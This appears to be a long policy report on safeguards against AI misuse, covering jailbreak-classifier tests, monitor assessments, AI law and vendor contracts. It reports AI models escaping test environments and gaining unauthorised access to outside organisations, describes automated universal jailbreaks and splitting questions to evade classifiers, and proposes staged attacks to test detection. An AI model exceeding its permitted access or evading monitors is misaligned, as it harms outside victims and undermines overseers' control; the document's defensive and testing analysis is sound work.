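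Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers instead of these, aiming for fewer false alarms, and warned that they might be easier to beat as a result. In tests before release, the smaller classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts. These attempts were all variations on 25 biology questions, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers can handle rewording but weak evidence that they work on other subjects. They also blocked 98.3% of the attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for an older version that had survived thousands of hours of attacks.

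The company also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying one could take days. The repair also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, which would inconvenience a drug company.

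Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to about six days a month. Its argument that the remaining risk is low depends on attackers needing the model's help over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might instead get a complete plan quickly and carry it out without the model.

### Newer classifiers and outside attacks

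In January 2026 Anthropic published a second generation of the system, Constitutional Classifiers++. It reads each of the model's answers together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the earlier system judged answers in isolation. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

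The new system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a large improvement on the 2025 version, although Claude Fable's broader safeguards block more.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provides a useful check on vendors' own results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. For biological misuse, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Needing seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a criminal group could pay a specialist to do it.

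In February 2026, researchers at the institute described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and also defeated the classifier that screened prompts for GPT-5. These systems had survived thousands of hours of human attacks, but that had not made them safe from automated ones. The attack needed a very large number of queries, many of which triggered the classifiers, so the researchers concluded that vendors should also monitor interactions in batches. This is good independent support for the idea behind EFS and PSP, though a patient human attacker would trigger far fewer flags.

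With their newest models, OpenAI published a refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic published a comparison of Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1. Neither measures detection of misuse across a customer's accounts.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments test whether an attacker can get a forbidden answer in a conversation. The best public figures are therefore for conversation-level safeguards, whose limits led the vendors to build EFS and PSP.

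Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report also mentions offline monitoring, in which a larger classifier examines conversations afterwards. Such a classifier can outperform the immediate check because it can take longer to run. But Anthropic does not report what share of misuse it catches.

The report considers an attacker who learns something dangerous by asking about seemingly harmless topics. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to work because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. That now looks optimistic, because dividing questions into parts worked well on GPT-5 in an experiment by Brown and colleagues later that year. The experiment didn't test Anthropic's classifiers, so it doesn't refute the claim, but Anthropic should publish a similar test of them.

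A test that finishes in an afternoon also can't show whether the software would connect questions asked months apart. Anthropic itself describes an attacker on a weapons project consulting the model for weeks or months, but EFS and PSP customers may delete records after 30 days.

The evidence is also concentrated on the most extreme harms. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, reviews the evidence, limitations and research priorities for five practices: filtering training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring, access control and testing before release. It is about extreme misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A bank worried about false job applicants or a clerk's stolen password would need different tests, because requests in those cases use the same words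 as honest work.

Finally, attackers in these experiments, including the public challenge, didn't have a large company's traffic to hide in. A thief using a company's key can send eight odd requests among thousands of legitimate ones, which makes them harder to detect.

### Checking who can read the records

Independent security audits are the most familiar check. OpenAI says independent auditors validate the testing and monitoring that protect its business customers' data. One common audit is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against standard criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

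For EFS or PSP, an auditor could check which employees have permission to use the decryption system, sample the access records, and find out whether one engineer can change the monitoring software without a colleague's approval. These checks give good evidence about everyday practice, but they can't rule out a breach that the access records missed. An ordinary SOC 2 audit also doesn't test whether a classifier catches thieves.

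The customer should make sure the audit covers the new service by name. OpenAI began rolling out PSP on 22 September, so an audit of its first six months in operation can't finish before late March 2027. For the EFS beta, the equivalent date is late May. A bank that uses EFS through Amazon Bedrock needs an audit of Amazon's part, because Amazon runs the detection there.

Customer-managed keys also provide some evidence, but vendors can overstate how conclusive it is. According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI says its staff have no copy of customers' keys and can't access the content. But an employee who could alter the detection software, or run commands under its identity, wouldn't need a copy of the keys to access the content.

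Hardware attestation could close much of this gap once OpenAI's Private Inference is out of alpha. Tetali argues that such technology offers stronger guarantees than policy alone because outsiders can audit those guarantees. Attestation can show which version of the detection software ran, but not how much misuse that software catches.

A bank can also check for leaks by putting a fake password or a unique web address in a few prompts and watching whether anyone uses it. If someone does, the bank knows the text has leaked and can start looking for the source. The bank should allow for automated systems that open links, and should choose decoys that its own staff won't use. If nobody uses a decoy, that proves very little, because a careful reader would leave it alone.

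### Planting test cases

The most direct way to test detection is to stage misuse and see whether an alert arrives. The customer needs the vendor's written permission first, because a realistic attack could get the customer's account suspended.

The easiest test checks only that alerts work. Antivirus companies have long used the EICAR test file, a harmless file that their products deliberately treat as a virus. An AI vendor could similarly give customers a phrase that always produces an alert. If a hospital sends the phrase and its security team receives no alert, something is wrong with the connection. If the alert arrives, the hospital still doesn't know whether the software would recognise a real attack.

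To test the safeguards, a bank's own testers could plan an attack on a fictitious company and divide it into eight ordinary-looking requests sent over two weeks. They could repeat the test with different wording, then with the requests split between two API keys. The bank would record how many attacks triggered an alert and how many requests the testers had sent by the time of each alert. This test is especially useful for PSP because it stores data selectively.

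A handful of tests won't give a precise catch rate. If the system flags 18 of 20 planted attacks, it has caught 90%, but the true rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it flags 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. Few customers could stage a hundred convincing attacks, but an industry body such as ARC, which helped design EFS, could organise a shared test in which each bank contributes a few. It could keep the cases secret so that vendors can't tune their software to them.

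False alarms are much easier to measure than missed attacks. A large bank can get a good estimate of the false alarm rate within weeks by recording how each alert turned out, but those records contain no information about attacks the software missed.

A second detector can help estimate how much misuse EFS misses. Suppose the bank's own security tools find ten cases of misuse in a year without any help from EFS, and EFS flagged six of them. This suggests that EFS catches about 60% of misuse. The true figure is probably lower, because both systems will tend to miss careful attacks. Still, the estimate is based on real misuse, and the bank can make it without the vendor's cooperation.

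### Outside assessors

A customer can't inspect the vendor's classifiers or compare its results with other customers'. An independent assessor working inside the vendor could do both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Banking and nuclear power already have on-site inspections.

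The first such assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026. One person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. It is encouraging that such a small exercise was useful, but the findings are also a reason to doubt monitoring systems that no outsider has attacked.

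A second assessment shows how restricted access can weaken the findings. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

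On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. None has a published assignment to test PSP. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors.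 The monitor assessment is the closest to what a PSP customer needs, but a monitor that catches a misbehaving model may still miss someone using a bank's stolen key.

The terms of access have drawn criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet existed for this work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

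These limits would matter somewhat less in a test of PSP, because an assessor could stage attacks and count the alerts without interviewing anyone. Interviews would still help find weaknesses that a test didn't cover, such as a type of alert that OpenAI's enforcement team routinely ignores.

Apollo may publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, as long as there is a deadline. Without one, a hospital could rely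 for months on a detector that both the vendor and the assessor know is broken.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm, and whether somebody reviews the flags properly. Their recommendations were meant for the vendors' internal AI agents, but the same checks apply to EFS and PSP.

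These services would be harder to assess because customers adopted them to keep outsiders away from their text. An assessor could use invented companies with realistic traffic, or volunteer customers' projects that contain no sensitive data. The assessor would also need to visit some customers, since their own employees now decide what happens to an alert.

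## What AI law requires of vendors and customers

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't require vendors to store or read their business customers' prompts. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires vendors of the most capable models to reduce the risk of serious harm from their use, but lets them choose how. Anthropic's 30-day rule and the services that followed it are therefore mostly the vendors' own choices, which customers accept by contract.

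### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act calls a vendor a provider and a customer a deployer. It has basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The vendor then has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

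A vendor of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, and protect it from theft. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a thief uses a bank's account to write malware, the vendor probably has no serious incident to report until the malware does damage, for example by shutting down a hospital.

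A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives vendors a way to show they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fraud by a clerk using a stolen password would usually fall outside all four.

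The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering prompts and answers, training a model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Signatories must also monitor a model's effects after release, for example through bug bounties, user feedback or "privacy-preserving logging". EFS and PSP fit the last of these well, but a vendor could argue that it complies without either.

The code also sets deadlines for a vendor's first report of a serious incident, counted from when the vendor learns that its model was involved.

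| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### What the Commission can do since August

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine vendors until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the vendor's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

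Vendors based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer their models there. They can also be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The compliance deadline for models on the market before August 2025 is August 2027, but this doesn't apply to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which all came out in 2026.

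The Commission's AI Office supervises AI models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If a bank builds a lending tool on Claude, Anthropic answers to the AI Office for Claude and the bank answers to a national authority for the tool.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

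California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that injures someone. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

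New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue, so older summaries often give the wrong ones. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office that will oversee the law is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises many banks and insurers.

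Neither state requires a developer to monitor its business customers. But if a vendor's published framework promises to search a month of traffic for cyberattacks, California can penalise the vendor under SB 53 for failing to do so. The promise would therefore need to account for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). If a vendor promises less, the state has less to enforce, which is a weakness of laws built on companies' own frameworks.

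Other states may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a frontier model safety bill passed in Illinois this year.

### Customers that use AI for credit or insurance

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy and setting a person's price or risk level for life or health insurance. The high-risk list does not include car insurance, and it exempts tools that detect financial fraud.

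These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Since August 2026, however, a bank that offers depositors its own chatbot has had to make sure they know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

From December 2027, a lender that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide their case. Before first use, the lender must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. It must report any serious incident it finds to the supplier and the authorities.

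The lender must keep the automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. An EFS bucket that deletes everything after 30 days won't meet this requirement. PSP's selected exchanges won't either, even if the lender keeps them for longer. The lender needs a separate record of how the system reached its decisions, though that record need not contain every prompt staff write.

US rules vary by state. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed and rewrote it, so a lender there should check the current text and start date.

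### When a customer takes on a vendor's duties

A customer can become a provider under the AI Act without training a model. For example, a bank that turns a general-purpose model into a tool for scoring loan applicants becomes the tool's provider, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. The bank must then manage the tool's risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The bank also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.

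The bank doesn't become responsible for the underlying model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a customer takes on that responsibility only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the customer doesn't know the original training computation for a model with systemic risk, it can use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

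Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples, usually takes far less. As a rough rule, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. If a bank fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of its own text, it needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ calculations.

The bank would have to do more than 5,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Writing instructions for the model or connecting it to the bank's documents doesn't count toward it. Under SB 53, the bank would have to use 10²⁶ calculations itself. The rules for model developers therefore apply to almost no customers, but the high-risk rules do apply to a customer that builds its own lending or hiring tool.

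### Misuse that only the customer can read

| Law | Must the vendor monitor business traffic? | Is ZDR allowed? | Who reports misuse that only the customer can read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | It must reduce risks from use, by methods it chooses | The Act doesn't address it | The vendor, once it knows; the customer has no general duty |
| AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The customer monitors its own system | The customer must keep the system's logs | The customer informs the supplier and the authorities |
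| SB 53 | Only if its framework promises this | The law doesn't address it | The vendor, for critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if its framework promises this | The law doesn't address it | The vendor, for critical safety incidents |

All these laws therefore allow vendors to offer ZDR, but none gives them a safe harbour for doing so. If an attacker used a ZDR account to cause a disaster, the Commission could still ask whether the vendor had done enough to reduce the risk.

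The reporting rules work badly when the vendor can't read the evidence. Suppose a thief uses a bank's stolen key to write ransomware, which then shuts down a hospital in Germany. If the bank uses PSP, OpenAI sees only that the bank had a severe cyber alert, while the bank's analyst finds the hospital's name in the records. OpenAI should report within two days of learning that its model was involved, but it may not learn this unless the bank tells it. The AI Act doesn't require the bank to tell OpenAI, because the stolen key belonged to an ordinary coding tool.

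The bank may have to tell its financial supervisor about the theft, but the AI Office won't necessarily get the information. The code of practice reduces this problem by directing vendors to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to give customers a way to report them. In California, anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state.

A contract could close most of the gap by requiring the customer to notify the vendor within 24 hours of finding that a confirmed alert was connected to serious harm. The notice would give the date, the type of attack and the kind of victim, but no prompts. The Commission could also publish guidance on whether a severe PSP alert is enough to start the vendor's reporting deadline. A vendor shouldn't be able to avoid reporting by designing a system that keeps it from learning what happened, but treating every automated alert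 as an incident would overwhelm the AI Office with false alarms.

### The escapes from test environments

The first big test of the Commission's powers concerns incidents in which no customer took part. OpenAI admits the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic admits that Claude reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It is still unresolved whether either company broke the AI Act.

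The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the details. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Such monitoring could include how vendors monitor customers, though the known incidents all happened in the vendors' own tests.

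Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening a formal investigation would not mean the Commission had found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

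The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording partly supports that argument, since it requires vendors to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The argument is weaker if the model involved was never on the market.

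Neither EFS nor PSP would have prevented these escapes, because both services monitor customers' traffic. The escapes matter to customers because an agent that breaks out of a vendor's test might also exceed its instructions inside a bank.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The agency has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

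The FTC has no rule on misuse monitoring, but its power to act against deceptive claims could still matter to customers. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption for video meetings while keeping keys that could give the company access to them. Zoom settled and agreed to improve its security. The FTC could bring a similar case against an AI vendor that told customers its staff couldn't read their records when an engineer could. It would be harder to bring a case against a vendor that kept its privacy promises but missed most attacks, unless the vendor had exaggerated how well its detection worked.

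### Who would set and check safeguards in the US

Three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI are before Congress, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to developers and private inspectors.

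| Proposal | Who would set safety standards | Who would check them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Mostly developers, as there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The government, which would have to approve each advanced model before release | Independent verification organisations |
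| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presented the original bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revision, but the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

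None of the three is mainly about monitoring customers. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, published by Trahan's office, defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or the model deceiving its developer in certain ways. Stealing a bank's API key doesn't give the thief access to the weights, so the theft would count only if it led to a catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act seems most likely to produce a rule on detecting misuse across requests, because the government would write the standards. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

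The executive branch is acting without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that interrupted Fable 5's release. The Center for American Progress argues that such steps amount to licensing in practice. In an August letter announced by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), five senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable oversight. A hospital that relies on one model has reason to prefer a published rule to a sudden order, even if the rule is strict.

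### The case for letting vendors set the rules

Vendors see attacks first and can change their safeguards quickly. Anthropic has shown that it can retrain a classifier in under an hour, while a regulator might need months to amend a technical rule. A badly written rule could also undo gains customers made in 2026. For example, a law requiring vendors to keep every prompt for 30 days would stop banks from holding their own records.

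Regulators also lack good tests to impose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its evaluations and audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist". The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes a similar point in support of licensed private verifiers, which it says would attract money and talent to inventing those tests.

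Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

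In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflects proposals it has promoted openly since June.

### The case for public standards

Misuse usually harms people who aren't the vendor's customers. If a thief uses a bank's AI account to attack a hospital, the hospital had no say in how closely the vendor watched that account. The bank and the vendor both save money if the system raises fewer alerts. Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic feared losing business if it required retention and its rivals didn't, and a minimum that applied to all vendors would remove much of that fear.

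Supporters of public rules also point to the summer's escapes. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that companies "write their own rules" while their models hack other companies. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compares reliance on AI companies with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

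Public standards still need competent people to apply them. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists a heavy workload for the new regulator, including licensing verifiers and reviewing every incident report. A private verifier that depends on a few large developers for its income may also hesitate to fail one. According to another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office check each year whether the verifiers remain independent.

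The case for public standards is stronger for the results of misuse monitoring than for its methods. A regulator could require outside tests with planted attacks but let the vendor choose what its software stores and let the customer hold the records. Regulators could start with existing test methods and publish the first results without a pass mark, since nobody yet knows what catch rate would be good for these services.

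## Who answers for harm: contracts and liability

The standard contracts make the customer responsible for nearly everything that happens under its account, probably including what a thief does with it. But these contracts bind only the companies that agree to them. If a thief uses a bank's AI account to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients can still sue the bank, the vendor or both. No court appears to have decided such a case, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about data breaches, bank fraud and consumer chatbots.

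### What customers agree to

A bank that accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has nearly the same rule. AWS's terms are the most explicit, holding customers responsible for what happens under their accounts even if they didn't authorise it or a third party did it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement.

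The vendors' lists of prohibited uses also apply beyond the company that signs the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's product. AWS applies its own list of prohibited AI uses to other companies' models, so a bank that uses Claude through AWS must follow both lists.

| | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (May 2025) | AWS (June 2026) |
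|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Includes breaking into computer systems, with healthcare and finance named | Includes illegal use and getting round safety measures | Includes harming people or helping others to do so |
| Customer's users | Must follow Anthropic's policies | Customer answers for them, including users of its own apps | Customer must immediately suspend a user who breaks the rules |
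| Stolen credentials | Customer must promptly report a suspected compromise | Customer must promptly report unauthorised access it knows about | Customer must secure its account |
| Suspension | If Anthropic reasonably believes a user broke its rules | For a violation or a "Security Emergency" | If use poses a security risk to anyone |
| Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Claims over its inputs, or over prohibited use by the customer or its users | Claims over its content, its apps or use that breaks the agreement | Claims over any activity under its account |
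| Outsiders' claims the seller must cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | 12 months' payments for the service involved, except for indemnities |

OpenAI's agreement has a newer version, dated 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of online terms, that version has the same 12-month cap, but customers would still need to check the other clauses.

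The last three rows matter most. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when an outsider makes a claim. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $3 million a year. If a mistake by Anthropic costs the bank $20 million, the bank can recover at most $3 million, and nothing for lost profits. If a bank employee uses Claude to attack a competitor, and the competitor wins $20 million from Anthropic in court, the bank must reimburse Anthropic in full because the $3 million cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

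It is less clear that a customer must cover claims over what a thief did. Anthropic's indemnity applies to use by the customer or its users, which Anthropic defines as the customer's "own customers and end users". A thief is probably neither, so the bank has a decent argument, though Anthropic could reply that the bank accepted responsibility for all activity under its account. The bank's argument would be weaker against OpenAI, which defines an end user as any party who "accesses the Services under Customer's Account", and AWS's indemnity is broader still.

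OpenAI gives more responsibility to customers that limit what it stores. Those with Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR are responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. On a plain reading, a hospital that trained and supervised its staff well would still break this rule if an employee used the model to write malware. The rule is easier to justify under ordinary ZDR, where OpenAI has no stored text to search. It also applies under ZDR with PSP, even though OpenAI runs the detection and the customer can't change what the software looks for.

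Large buyers can get better terms. In the version of its agreement that the US government approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and removed the liability cap for deaths and injuries caused by its own negligence. It also gave up the right to suspend an agency merely for breaking OpenAI's policies. A bank may not get all of this, because OpenAI had little choice about the indemnity, since federal law generally forbids agencies to sign open-ended ones. That law doesn't explain the injury exception, so a bank or hospital could reasonably ask for it too.

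Customers should be especially careful with new features because OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, a term that includes alpha releases such as Private Inference.

### When another company resells the model

Many law firms and small banks use AI models through specialist software. Anthropic's terms allow a company to build a contract-review tool on Claude and sell it to law firms, but the company would need Anthropic's express approval to resell plain access to Claude.

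The software company is Anthropic's customer, so it is responsible to Anthropic for how all 400 firms use the tool. If a paralegal at one firm uses it to write phishing emails and a victim wins $5 million from Anthropic, the software company has to reimburse Anthropic and then try to recover the money from the law firm. If that firm pays $60,000 a year for the tool under a contract that caps its liability at a year's fees, the software company would recover $60,000 and lose $4.94 million. The software company should therefore make each law firm promise it at least as much as it has promised Anthropic, though a small firm may well decide not to buy the tool on those terms.

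Anthropic may suspend the software company's access over one user's violation, which would cut off the other 399 firms too. It also disclaims liability for any resulting losses. OpenAI's terms are milder because it may first ask the customer to suspend the user, and it promises reasonable efforts to keep any suspension narrow. A reseller can reduce the risk to other clients by giving each client its own safety identifier.

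The chain is also longer on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that Anthropic sells the Claude models there under its own terms. The software company therefore owes indemnities to both Anthropic and AWS, while Amazon runs the misuse detection.

Somebody also has to receive the alerts. If the software company receives them, its security staff may need to read a law firm's privileged drafts to investigate. If the law firm receives them, it needs its own storage and someone to monitor it. Anthropic said in September that it was working to support products from other companies whose clients are eligible for EFS. Until a reseller can say exactly where its product's alerts go, a law firm should assume that nobody at the firm will see them.

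The law firm still bears its own professional duties. Anthropic requires that a qualified person review legal or personalised investment advice before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, and that the individual know AI was involved. Internal research and drafting are exempt. OpenAI's *Service terms* similarly leave customers responsible for decisions they make with its financial products.

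Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant pursue discrimination claims against the supplier of employers' screening software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

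### Negligence

An outsider who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Duty is the first obstacle when a criminal did the damage, because US courts generally don't require a company to protect strangers from criminals unless it helped create the danger or has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

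Liability also depends on the type of loss. Courts are much more willing to compensate a patient for an injury than a hospital for lost income. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover purely financial losses from the gas company.

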